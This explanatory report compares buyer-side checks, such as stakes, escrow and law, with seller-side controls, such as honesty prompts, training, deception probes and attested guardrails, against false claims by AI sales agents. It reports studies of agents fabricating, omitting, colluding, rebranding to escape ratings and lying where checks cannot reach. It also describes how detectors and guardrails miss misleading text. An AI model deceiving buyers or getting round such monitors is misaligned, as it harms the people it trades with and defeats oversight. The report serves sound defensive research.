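Insuring a claim requires an outcome that someone can observe later and that neither side can easily manipulate. Next year's laptop battery capacity only partly qualifies, because the buyer could wear the batteries out. The promise should therefore include a limit on charging cycles, which laptops record.

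### Staking money on a claim

A promise to pay is worth little if the seller later refuses or has no money. With a staked claim, the seller deposits the money with the marketplace or another third party before the sale. A buyer who thinks the claim is false can pay a fee to challenge it. If an adjudicator finds that the claim was false, the buyer receives the stake. If nobody challenges the claim successfully within a set period, the seller gets the stake back.

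Suppose a buyer will pay $480 per laptop if the seller stakes money on the claim that the batteries are above 90%, and $430 otherwise. The seller earns an extra $2,000 on 40 laptops by staking the claim. If a false claim leads to a successful challenge 80% of the time, the stake must exceed $2,500 to make lying unprofitable on average. The same logic sets the deterrence threshold for spot checks. The table shows the result for a $3,000 stake, assuming that the adjudicator wrongly takes an honest seller's stake 1% of the time and that tying up money costs 10% a year.

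| | Batteries above 90% | Batteries at 78% |
|---|---|---|
| Extra revenue | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Average loss of stake | $30 | $2,400 |
| Cost of tying up the stake for a month | $25 | $25 |
| Net gain from staking | $1,945 | −$425 |

Only the honest seller stakes money, so the buyer learns something from the stake before measuring any batteries. The buyer also needs a reason to challenge. If a challenge costs $200, it is worthwhile whenever the buyer has more than about a 7% chance of winning the $3,000.

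A stake, like spot checks, doesn't deter an agent that has unknowingly made up the battery figure. But a buyer who wins a challenge keeps $2,800 after the fee, which more than covers the $2,000 loss.

### How people and agents respond to stakes

Mehta, Nichols and colleagues (2025) report in *Market Design Interventions for Safer Agentic AI* that staking claims limited deception in an online marketplace experiment with 250 people and about 5,000 rounds of advertised sales. Their working paper, *Truth Warrants Increase Economic Value and Accelerate Product Sales in Digital Marketplaces* (2025), gives detailed results for an experiment of the same size.

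In the working paper's experiment, all the participants were buyers. Half used a market with only seller ratings, and half used one where sellers could also back their claims with a stake. In each of up to seven rounds, a participant could buy up to three products from seven sellers, all of which advertised high quality. The sellers were programs that followed scripts, such as always cheating or staying honest until the last round. A high-quality product was worth 14 points to the buyer and a low-quality one was worth 6.

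| Seller's strategy | Production cost | Price | Stake lost | Profit if sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low quality, no stake | 2 | 10 | 0 | 8 |
| High quality, staked | 6 | 12 | 0 | 6 |
| High quality, no stake | 6 | 10 | 0 | 4 |
| Low quality, staked and challenged | 2 | 12 | 8 | 2 |

The researchers derive a rule that the stake should exceed the whole profit from a false sale, which here is 12 − 2 = 10. The stake was only 8, so a caught liar still made a profit of 2. That stake still made a false staked claim less profitable than honesty, but a false claim without a stake earned the most if anyone bought the product. Stakes could therefore protect buyers only if buyers avoided unstaked products.

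Buyers tended to avoid unstaked products. The paper's regression implies that, with neutral ratings, a staked product sold about 0.49 units per round, compared with 0.19 for an unstaked product in the same market and 0.37 for a product in the ratings-only market. Staked products also made their first sale about 3.3 rounds earlier than unstaked ones in the same market, and about 1.8 rounds earlier than products in the ratings-only market. Part of the 3.3-round gap arose because unstaked products took longer to make a first sale than products in the ratings-only market.

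These results are fairly good evidence that buyers value a stake, though the researchers didn't assign stakes at random. The consistently honest seller staked every claim, so some of the extra sales may reflect its good record. The results are much weaker evidence that stakes make sellers honest, because the sellers followed scripts. The researchers report fewer false claims in the market with stakes, but they note in their draft that the difference still needs statistical testing.

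Despite this protection, buyers ended up worse off overall. Staked products cost 20% more and buyers had the same budget, so total sales were 11.4% lower. Some buyers also challenged true claims and lost the fee.

In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, ten GPT-4o sellers and ten GPT-4o buyers traded for ten rounds, and the researchers ran each version of the market five times. A seller earned $6 by selling a low-quality product as high-quality, compared with $4 for honestly selling a high-quality one. If the seller had staked $8 on the false claim and the buyer challenged it, the seller lost the stake, for a net loss of $2.

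| Average per run | Ratings only | Ratings and stakes |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 357.0 | 461.6 |
| Misrepresented sales | 45.8 | 14.0 |
| Sellers' total profit | $1,234 | $1,625 |
| Buyers' total benefit | $776 | $1,485 |

The share of misrepresented sales fell from about 13% to 3%. The researchers then sent the sellers messages about financial pressure and let them talk to each other. With stakes, misrepresentation almost disappeared when the pressure came from platform fees or debt. But in a price war, sellers misrepresented 8.0 sales per run with stakes and 9.8 without, a difference well within the variation between runs.

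It is unclear why stakes reduced misrepresentation in this market. Buyers had more than enough money to buy all the goods, and every listed product sold. A seller could therefore lie without staking anything and keep the full $6, and the researchers acknowledge that a rational seller would do so. Misrepresentation may have fallen partly because of how GPT-4o responded to reading about stakes in its instructions.

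The researchers also predict that if buyers refuse unstaked claims of high quality, honest sellers will stake their claims and liars will find no customers. A principal that wants this protection should therefore tell its agent to give no credit to an unstaked claim when a stake was available. Some evidence suggests that human buyers already discount such claims. Chicago Booth reports that Elfenbein, Fisman and McManus studied eBay sellers who claimed to support charities after Hurricane Katrina, and found that unsupported claims had little effect when other sellers made verifiable promises.

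### Holding the payment

A buyer can also protect itself by not paying until it has what it ordered. Goenka, Pathak and Asthana (2026), in *TessPay*, propose a system for doing this when agents buy services or goods:

1. The buyer's agent agrees the terms and records them in mandates like those in AP2.
2. The buyer's money goes into escrow, where a program on a blockchain holds it until a set condition is met.
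3. The other agent does the work. Meanwhile, the system collects evidence, such as notarised records of web connections and attestations from secure hardware.
4. Validators check the evidence. If it meets the agreed conditions, the program releases the money. If the check fails or time runs out, the buyer gets a refund.

Larger payments require more evidence. Payments under $10 can go through with little more than proof of authorisation and a simple receipt. Those from $10 to $1,000 need a notarised record, and those above $1,000 need several notaries or an additional hardware attestation. The $19,200 laptop order would fall into the top tier, which can also include a period for challenges before the money moves.

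TessPay mainly shows that an agent carried out a task. For the laptops, it could prove that the carrier's website reported a delivery, but the proof would be the same if the 40 laptops had weak batteries. Goenka and colleagues leave judging the quality of the result to future work and report no performance measurements.

The buyer could instead make payment depend on a battery test by an agreed tester. For the claim about next year's capacity, it could pay $17,200 after delivery and leave the last $2,000 in escrow for a year. The buyer then doesn't have to recover money from a seller that has disappeared, but the seller has to wait for its money and needs protection against a buyer that wrongly disputes the result.

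A refund protects the buyer but may not deter the seller from lying. Suppose an undetected lie earns the seller $2,000, the test catches it 80% of the time, and a caught seller takes the laptops back and pays $300 for shipping. Lying still earns the seller $160 on average. A stake can be larger than the seller's gain from lying, so it can deter lies that a refund wouldn't.

### Penalties based on complaints

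If sellers won't stake money or wait for payment, a marketplace can still lower the ratings of those who attract complaints. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, designed a penalty for marketplaces that never learn whether a claim was true. Language models acting as merchants wrote product listings from partial information in real catalogues. Even when the researchers told them to be honest, 63–80% of the attributes they added were unsupported by the product's full record.

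The marketplace sees only complaints, and some satisfied buyers complain by mistake. Let D be a merchant's complaint rate and r its reputation, from 0 to 1. The marketplace lowers the merchant's reputation by

c × (1 + λr) × max(0, D − τ)

τ is the complaint rate that the marketplace tolerates, c sets the overall severity of the penalty, and λ sets how much heavier the penalty is for trusted sellers. In the experiments, τ was about 7.5% and λ about 3.6. A seller with a 5% complaint rate therefore received no penalty, while one with a 20% rate was penalised for the 12.5 percentage points above τ. The penalty was 4.6 times as heavy for a seller with a perfect reputation as for one with none. Yang and colleagues assume that buyers scrutinise trusted sellers less, so each false claim by a trusted seller draws fewer complaints.

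Honest merchants kept all of their sales under this rule, compared with 89–96% under the other penalties. But the penalty alone barely changed what the models wrote. They fabricated less only when, after their reputation fell, software added a note to their prompt suggesting that they reconsider what might have caused the drop. A version of the note that stayed in the prompt reduced fabrication by 57 and 62 percentage points for two open models and by 17 and 34 points for two commercial ones. The note has to be added on the seller's side, so a dishonest seller could leave it out. Without it, the penalty protects buyers mainly by sending them to other sellers.

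Ratings work only against false claims that buyers eventually discover. Buyers will complain about weak batteries, but not about an invented rival bid if they never learn it was invented. A lower rating also doesn't compensate buyers who have already lost money.

Sellers can escape a bad rating by starting again under a new name. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* probed sellers' plans in the ratings-only market, and 63% of the responses showed an intention to do this. Every seller also planned to take advantage of the final round, after which ratings no longer mattered. A stake still works in both cases because the seller puts up money for each claim.

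### What the law already does

A buyer without a stake or held payment may still have a legal claim. The rules vary by jurisdiction, and courts have decided few cases about AI agents, so applying general rules to the laptop sale involves some guesswork.

| Legal route | Jurisdiction | What the seller must have known | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of express warranty | US states except Louisiana, under the Uniform Commercial Code | Nothing | The difference in value, here $2,000 |
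| Material misrepresentation | US states that follow the Restatement (Second) of Contracts | Nothing | Cancelling the contract: laptops returned, $19,200 refunded |
| Misrepresentation Act 1967 | England and Wales | Nothing for cancellation; the seller avoids damages by proving it reasonably believed the claim | Cancellation, damages or both |
| Fraud | US states, England and Wales | That the claim was false, or the seller was reckless about its truth | Damages, including punitive damages in many US states |

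An express warranty is especially useful to a buyer who can't tell whether a false claim was a mistake or a lie. Under section 2-313 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a seller's statement of fact about goods creates a warranty if it becomes part of the basis of the bargain. The seller doesn't have to intend a warranty or use the word "warranty". Saying "the batteries tested above 90%" could therefore make the firm liable whether its agent invented the figure or hid the real one. Saying "these are great laptops" probably wouldn't, because the Code excludes mere opinion and praise.

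Claims about the future need more careful wording. The law of misrepresentation mostly covers statements of existing fact, so it may not cover a forecast that the batteries will last. A promise that they will hold 85% after a year can be a warranty under the Uniform Commercial Code. If the warranty explicitly covers future performance, the time limit for suing starts when the buyer discovers the fault or should have discovered it. Otherwise, it normally starts at delivery.

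The buyer should also get the claim into the signed checkout, where it proves what the seller promised. In US states that apply the Code, a written contract that the parties intend to be complete can prevent the buyer from relying on earlier statements. A battery figure that appears only in the agents' conversation might then not help the buyer, even if the record of that conversation is perfect.

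A fraud suit can bring larger damages but is harder to win. The buyer has to show what the seller knew, and courts have not settled how this applies to a firm whose agent lied without any employee knowing. But a lawsuit can force the seller to disclose its agent's logs, which a buyer can't normally see. The buyer then has some chance of exposing even an invented rival bid, though they would need some reason to suspect the lie before suing. In *Kabatchnick v. Hanover-Elm Building Corp.* (1952), the highest court in Massachusetts allowed a tenant to sue a landlord for inventing a rival offer to get a higher rent.

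*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a decision of British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, shows that a firm can be liable for its software's mistake. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced bereavement fares. It told him he could claim the reduction within 90 days of buying his ticket. But the airline didn't allow claims after travel and refused to pay.

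Air Canada argued that it wasn't responsible for what the chatbot said. The tribunal took this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and rejected it. It found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation because the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to ensure that the chatbot was accurate, and it awarded C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees. The tribunal could reach this finding without establishing what the chatbot "believed". The decision doesn't bind other courts, and it involved a consumer talking to an airline's chatbot rather than two firms' agents negotiating.

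### Does the buyer have to check?

The chatbot's answer linked to the correct policy, so Moffatt could have found it. The tribunal still found it reasonable for him to rely on the chatbot, because a customer has no reason to know that one part of an airline's website is more accurate than another.

Other jurisdictions have similar rules, with exceptions. In England and Wales, the Court of Appeal held in *Redgrave v Hurd* (1881) that a buyer could cancel a contract over a false statement about a law practice's income, even though he had declined to examine papers that would have exposed it. In the United States, the Restatement (Second) of Torts allows the victim of a fraudulent statement to rely on it without investigating, unless the victim knows it is false or it is obviously false.

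New York can be stricter with businesses that could easily have found out the truth. But in *DDJ Management v. Rhone Group* (2010), its highest court said that a party who insists on a written representation is often justified in relying on it instead of making its own inquiries. In *CBS v. Ziff-Davis* (1990), the buyer had doubted the seller's figures before completing the purchase, but the same court let it sue on an express warranty because it had paid for a promise that the figures were accurate.

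Skipping a check therefore doesn't usually defeat a legal claim, but ignoring the result of one might. If the buyer's agent had downloaded a log showing 78% and overlooked it, a seller could argue that the buyer knew the truth. There is no clear rule yet on when a firm counts as knowing something that only its AI agent has read.

### When the protection fails

All of these protections depend on someone being able to prove what happened. In the staking example, the adjudicator took the stake from 80% of sellers who made false claims and only 1% of those who made true ones. If it couldn't tell true claims from false ones, honest sellers would lose their stakes as often as liars, and no stake would separate the two groups. Both marketplace experiments avoided this problem by settling every challenge correctly. *Truth Warrants Increase Economic Value and Accelerate Product Sales in Digital Marketplaces*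 proposes that a jury of users decide real disputes, but jurors who have only a written complaint can't measure a battery.

Warranties and lawsuits also fail if the seller can't pay. If the selling firm has only $500 left, a judgment for $2,000 is worth at most $500. A dishonest seller can plan for this by keeping little money in the firm and setting up another when claims arrive. The buyer is better protected if someone else already holds the money, which is the main advantage of stakes and escrow.

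Disputing a small purchase can easily cost more than the loss. A buyer who overpays $50 for a laptop won't pay $200 to challenge the claim. Moffatt recovered his money through an online tribunal for small claims, but the decision came more than a year after he asked for the refund. Cheap automated decisions would help when software can settle the claim from a record, as with a late delivery, but not when someone has to inspect the goods.

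Stakes also favour sellers with spare cash. A small refurbisher with ten open orders like this one would have $30,000 tied up, even if every claim it made was true. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* shows that honest sellers can offer fewer high-quality goods if stakes and production costs come out of the same budget. An insurer could post the stake for a fee, but it would probably charge more to a seller with no record, even an honest one.

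## Does verification by the receiver work better than controls on the speaking agent?

Verification by the receiver probably works better for a single fact that someone other than the seller can confirm. A battery test, for example, works the same way whatever the seller's agent is like, while controls on the agent have had effects ranging from dramatic to none. But many statements in a negotiation can't be checked this way, and for those the buyer depends on how the seller's agent behaves. No published experiment seems to compare the two approaches on the same deals, so any ranking has to rely on separate studies with different models and measures.

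### Giving the agent its records

Grounding means connecting an agent to records and having it base its answers on them. It is the obvious remedy for confabulation, since an agent with the battery log doesn't have to guess. Calibration training addresses the same problem by teaching a model to express only as much confidence as its accuracy justifies. An agent without the log should then say it doesn't know the figure. No trading experiment seems to have tested calibration training, so its effect on sales claims is unclear.

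Access to records may help less than expected. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) examines 2,583 emails from Vending-Bench Arena, in which several agents run competing vending businesses for a simulated year. The agents' instructions mentioned neither honesty nor deception. About 12.6% of the emails contained a false factual claim, manipulation, collusion or a threat, and false claims made up roughly two thirds of these.

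For all 137 false claims about payments, the sender could have found the truth in its own bank ledger, and in 73% of cases it had read the ledger within the previous simulated day. Of the emails containing a claim that the agent could check with its tools, only 20.5% came immediately after it had checked at least one such claim. The claims that agents had just checked were false more often than the others (44.1% against 29.1%), although the difference was not statistically clear after adjusting for the type of claim and the model. Perhaps agents look things up mainly when the situation is already confusing.

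The agents may have misread, forgotten or ignored the ledger. The main judge model had access to the reasoning behind 131 of the emails with false claims and found no explicit intent to deceive. But it had only summaries of that reasoning, so it could have missed some lies.

So connecting a laptop seller's agent to the battery log isn't enough. Ordinary software should also compare each draft message with the log before it is sent, much as Basu's NabaOS compares answers with tool receipts. This check requires a record of the relevant facts. Another 70 false claims in the Arena concerned past transfers of products between agents, and the agents had no tool that listed those transfers.

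### Telling the agent to be honest

The easiest control to apply is a sentence in the agent's instructions. Tang, Bai and colleagues (2026) report the clearest success with this control in *Toolflation*. They built a market for real software tools that fetch data from Amazon or Instagram, and first ran every tool on every target to learn which tools could answer which questions. Each seller's agent then saw a real output from its own tool and wrote the tool's description, with the sole goal of getting the tool selected more often. Buyers' agents chose a tool from the descriptions alone.

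Sellers running on Gemini 3.8 Flash soon claimed data that their tools didn't return. In the Amazon market, their listings averaged 3.9 claims unsupported by the output they had seen, and buyers chose a suitable tool for only 41% of questions. The researchers then added one sentence to the sellers' instructions, telling them to claim only the data their tools provided. Unsupported claims fell to 0.8 per listing, and buyers' success rate rose to 94%. When the instructions instead stressed that revenue depended entirely on being selected, unsupported claims rose to 5.4 per listing and buyers' success rate fell to 30%.

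Other experiments have been less encouraging.

| Agents | What the researchers measured | Without an honesty instruction | With one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash sellers (Tang and colleagues) | Unsupported claims per listing | 3.9 | 0.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol sellers (Tang and colleagues) | Unsupported claims per listing | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Merchants on four older models (Yang and colleagues) | Share of added product attributes that were fabricated | 82–99% | 43–93% |
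| Office agents keeping a secret (Taraz and colleagues) | Agents making false claims, per 100 | 30 | 28 |

The figures for Yang and colleagues' merchants cover six wordings of the honesty instruction, all tested in runs that pushed the merchants to win at all costs. The only wording that helped much was a warning that fabrication would damage the merchant's reputation, and it worked only on the two commercial models, where fabrication fell to 48% and 43%. In Taraz and colleagues' simulated company, the number of agents that misled without making a specific false claim rose from 34 to 38, which could be due to chance.

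The difference may lie in what honesty required of each group of agents. Tang and colleagues' sellers had the relevant facts and only had to leave some claims out. The merchants saw only some of each product's true attributes, so some of their fabrications were probably guesses. The office agents had to be honest while keeping information confidential, though they could have declined to give a reason. Precise wording alone doesn't seem to explain the success, because one of the six instructions for the merchants was a verification checklist.

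### Changing the model

Developers can also try to build honesty into the model itself, so that its honesty depends less on each seller's instructions. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives*, which introduced KnownLieBench, includes a small test in which Llama-3.1-8B was trained on its own customer-service conversations, limited to those where the customer got what the firm owed them. When the trained model faced a business incentive to deny customers what they were owed, it lied in 40% of conversations, down from 51%. The two other training methods tested had no clear effect.

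That is a modest gain, but it came from light training of a small model. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 told almost no lies under the same incentive, which shows that much lower rates of lying are possible. The benchmark can't show which part of their training caused this.

Training can also make the remaining lies more effective. Another version of the KnownLieBench experiment was meant to make the model more honest by training it on conversations selected according to whether a judge model had found a lie in them. This didn't clearly change how often the trained model lied under the incentive. But in conversations without an incentive, the share of its lies that succeeded rose from 41% to 76%, which a developer who only counted lies would have missed.

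A developer can also edit a model's internals. In *Can LLMs Lie?*, researchers told a small Llama model to give false answers to simple factual questions. When they switched off 12 of its 1,024 attention heads, the components that move information between words, it gave false answers only about as often as it normally got such questions wrong. A similar edit might stop a seller's agent from hiding a log that shows 78%, but it wouldn't stop an agent without a log from making up a figure of 90%.

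### Reading the model's internal states

A detector can look for signs of deception in a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. *AgentDecept* (2026) tests simple detectors called probes on records of Gemini agents' actions in tool-using tasks. The researchers ran these records through a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and read that model's activations.

The probe for falsified statements gave a falsified case a higher score than an honest one 97.9% of the time. But a working detector needs a threshold for raising an alarm. At a threshold that raised false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, the probe caught 56.8% of the runs containing falsification. When the false-alarm rate was cut to 1%, it caught only 18.9%. A combined detector that also looked for concealment and evasive answers caught 35.9% of the deceptive runs at the 2% threshold.

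If a detector wrongly flags 2% of honest messages and its errors are independent, an honest agent that sends ten messages has about an 18% chance of being flagged at least once. A seller could use such a detector to pick out messages for a closer look, but blocking every message it flags would disrupt many honest deals.

The detector can run on a different model, so an outside auditor might not need access to the speaking agent's activations. The auditor would still need the record of what the agent had seen and done, which the seller holds.

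### The missing comparison

A proper comparison would test the same sellers with and without a control, against buyers with and without a check, and measure the buyers' losses. KnownLieBench comes closest because it varied the model's training and the customers' readiness to check, but never both at once.

The 11 models that lied most readily did so in about 38% of conversations, regardless of how much the customer trusted them. But 58% of the lies succeeded against trusting customers, compared with 18% against distrustful ones, who were more likely to look up the policy. That is roughly 22 successful lies per 100 conversations with trusting customers and 7 with distrustful ones, a reduction of about two thirds. The honesty training reduced the number of lies by about a fifth.

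In these figures, checking by the receiver worked better than controls on the speaking agent. But the figures come from different models, and looking up an official policy is among the easiest checks a receiver can make.

Tang and colleagues' market gives a comparison that is more favorable to speaker-side controls. A buyer who always picked a tool that could answer, if one existed, would have succeeded on 98% of the Amazon questions, which is the most that perfect checking could have achieved. One sentence in the sellers' instructions brought buyers to 94% without any checking. The study didn't test buyers who could see records of what each tool returned, so nobody knows how close real checking would have come to 98%.

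Suspicion helps less when the receiver has no evidence to check claims against. *Agent Bazaar* (2026) simulated a used-car market in which one dishonest principal controlled six of the 12 sellers. Making the buyers' agents more sceptical cut the dishonest sellers' share of revenue by about 30% and left the volume of trade similar. Agents left to their own judgement can do very badly. When Yang and colleagues gave four models two listings for the same product, one honest and one padded with invented features, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash chose the padded one at least 95% of the time. Buyers' agents therefore need to check claims against outside evidence rather than rely on a clever reading of the sales pitch.

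### Why a buyer shouldn't rely on the seller's controls

Controls on the speaking agent work best when they fit the cause of the falsehood. Editing out a model's ability to lie doesn't stop it from guessing, and connecting it to a ledger doesn't stop it from contradicting the ledger. An independent battery test can reveal a false claim whatever its cause, and the buyer can order one without knowing anything about the agent that wrote "above 90%".

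The buyer usually won't know which model wrote a listing, and the model matters a lot. In Tang and colleagues' market, all the sellers had the same goal and the same kind of information, but by the final round, Gemini 3.8 Flash sellers made 4.7 unsupported claims per Amazon listing, while sellers on the other four models averaged at most 0.8. Even knowing which company made the model wouldn't help much, because in the Arena, rates of misconduct varied more than four times as much among one company's models as between companies.

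A model's good record may also fail to predict how it behaves when circumstances change. *DecepEval* (2026) tested nine leading models on 1,532 tasks, each in a neutral version and a version that added pressure, an incentive, a conflict or an opportunity to deceive. The added conditions increased deception even in models that rarely deceived in the neutral versions.

The most basic objection to relying on the seller is that the seller may profit from false claims. Each of Tang and colleagues' markets included four tools that could answer fewer than one in ten questions. No buyer chose these tools with their original descriptions. After Gemini 3.8 Flash sellers inflated the descriptions, the weak tools won between 867 and 1,926 sales per market. The owner of such a tool would lose nearly all of these sales by adding the honesty sentence. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that vendors might leave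 it out, and propose that the marketplace publish records of what each tool returns.

Penalties can give a firm a reason to keep its agent honest, but mostly when someone is likely to discover its false statements. Controls that nobody outside the firm can see do little to help a buyer decide whom to trust.

### What only the speaking side can prevent

A seller's agent can mislead without stating anything that a record would contradict. *Used Car Salesbots?* gives an example in which a seller willing to accept $1.29 asked for $1.95 and called it a "fair price". The buyer couldn't look up the seller's limit, and nobody can test whether a price is "fair". Omissions are also common alongside outright lies. In a KnownLieBench sample of lies, pooled from conversations with and without orders to deceive, 88% of the lies about security deposits and 86% of those about vehicle recalls involved omission.

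Fact-checking can miss deceptive messages, as the Arena emails show. Li and colleagues used a judge model to read each email and software to compare its factual claims with the simulation's records. Sixty-nine emails passed both checks even though the senders' recorded reasoning showed that they were knowingly misrepresenting something. With two other judge models, the counts were 91 and 131. A buyer would have had only the emails and, at best, the records, while the seller could also have monitored its agent's reasoning, though such monitoring is imperfect.

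Controls on the speaking agent also protect people who can't or won't check its claims. A company buying 40 laptops can pay for battery tests, but someone buying one laptop for a child probably won't. An honest agent serves both equally well. A developer can also fix a model once for everyone who deals with it, rather than leaving each buyer to pay for its own checks.

Finally, stopping an agent from making a false claim can save a deal that the buyer would abandon after discovering the falsehood. Laptops with 78% batteries are still worth $430 each to the buyer. If the agent reports the true figure, the two sides can bargain over a lower price. If the agent claims 90% and a test shows 78%, the buyer has paid for the test and may no longer want to deal with this seller at any price.

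### Do checks treat mistakes and lies alike?

Verification by the receiver works better than controls on the speaking agent when the buyer checks a single stated fact, such as the battery figure. It doesn't work better over a whole negotiation, because a strategic agent can choose what to misstate.

Suppose a seller's agent makes ten equally important statements, and the buyer checks eight of them perfectly. An agent that confabulates is equally likely to get any of the ten wrong, so the checks catch 80% of its errors on average. An agent that wants to deceive, and knows which eight the buyer checks, lies only in the other two, so the checks catch none of its lies.

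The buyer can partly fix this by keeping its choice secret. If all ten statements are checkable and the buyer picks eight at random after the agent has committed to them, it also catches 80% of lies. The buyer can announce how many statements it will check, but not which ones. Secrecy doesn't help with statements that nobody can check, and a strategic agent would probably favour those.

There is some evidence that agents shift in this way. In MixTalk, Grok moved from fabricating information to omitting it when the receiver learned the truth of everything Grok stated. But that result involves one pair of models, and few experiments have let agents study a buyer's checks and adapt. In Ghosh's benchmark of false messages, every lie that got through relied on genuine but outdated evidence, so agents might turn to such evidence next.

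Mistakes aren't entirely random either. Agents are more likely to guess when they lack a record, and the buyer may then have nothing to check the guess against. If the refurbisher never tested the batteries, the seller's agent has no log to read and the buyer has no certificate to ask for. The 80% figure may be too optimistic for mistakes as well, unless the buyer can test the laptops itself.

The table compares the safeguards for the five laptop claims. No experiment has measured most of these combinations, so the ratings are judgements about how each safeguard should work.

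| Claim | Seller's controls against a mistake | Seller's controls against a lie | Buyer's checks against a mistake | Buyer's checks against a lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The price is $480 each | Strong: a pricing system blocks wrong quotes | Partial: honesty training | Strong: a signed offer | Strong: a signed offer, though the seller may fail to deliver |
| The agent may sell for the firm | Strong: software enforces the agent's limits | Partial: honesty training, but nothing against an impostor | Strong: a credential from the firm | Strong: a credential from the firm |
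| The batteries tested above 90% | Strong if there is a test log: software compares the claim with it | Partial: honesty training, detectors | Strong: an independent test | Strong: an independent test of the same machines |
| This morning's stock check showed 40 units | Strong: software compares the claim with the tool's result | Partial: the same software, if the firm wants the truth told | Strong: an attested tool output | Strong only if someone independent of the seller attests to it |
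| Another buyer has offered $500 | Partial: software looks for a record of the offer | Partial: honesty training | Usually none: the buyer can ignore the claim | Usually none: the buyer can ignore the claim |

The seller's controls rate no higher than "partial" against lies because they all depend on the firm wanting an honest agent. The buyer's checks are strong for the first four claims but almost useless for the claim about the rival bid, where the only real protection against a lie is an honest agent.

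### Proof that a control ran

A buyer might trust the seller's controls more if it could confirm that they were switched on. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, designed a way to do this. A guardrail is software that screens what an agent receives, does or writes. Their system uses secure hardware to prove that a particular guardrail was in place when the agent produced a response:

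1. The seller takes a guardrail whose code is public and puts it inside a wrapper program, also public, that handles all of the agent's inputs and outputs.
2. The secure hardware loads the wrapper and records a hash of it. The seller then loads its own agent, which stays private.
3. The buyer sends a message. The agent drafts a response, and the guardrail screens it.
4. The hardware signs a document containing the hash of the wrapper and a hash of the message and response.
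5. The buyer calculates the expected hash from the public code and compares it with the one in the document. It also checks the signature and confirms that the response hasn't changed.

The researchers tested the system with OpenClaw agents on secure hardware in Amazon's cloud. They altered the guardrail's code in 10 trials, the signed document in 100 and the agent's response in another 100, and the checks detected every change. Running the guardrail and the agent in the secure environment took 25–38% longer than running them normally. Producing the proof added about a tenth of a second, and checking it took about five milliseconds. The server cost only about $0.19 an hour, though that was 18.5 times as much as a basic one.

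This gives the buyer good evidence that the seller ran the guardrail it advertises. It is much weaker evidence that the response is true, because guardrails make mistakes. One of those tested, a fact-checker that extracts claims from a response and searches the web for evidence, flagged 81% of false claims but also about 39% of true ones. At that rate, an honest seller would struggle to get an ordinary sales message through. Web searches would also probably find nothing about the batteries in 40 particular laptops.

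Because the code is public, a dishonest seller can also test different wordings in private until it finds a misleading one that passes the guardrail. Jin and colleagues give the example of a financial news agent that presents a valid proof while misleading its users. They also warn that a flaw in the wrapper could let the agent bypass the guardrail, and advise against advertising the proof as a proof of safety. The buyer also has to trust the cloud provider.

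A guardrail designed for trade might be more useful than a general fact-checker. For the stock check, the guardrail could query the warehouse's server itself and block any message that gives a different number. The buyer would then have something close to an attested tool output. For the rival bid, it could block any mention of another offer unless the agent had received one. This would stop an agent from inventing a bid, which a buyer's checks normally can't do, but it wouldn't stop a firm from sending its own agent a fake offer from a friend.
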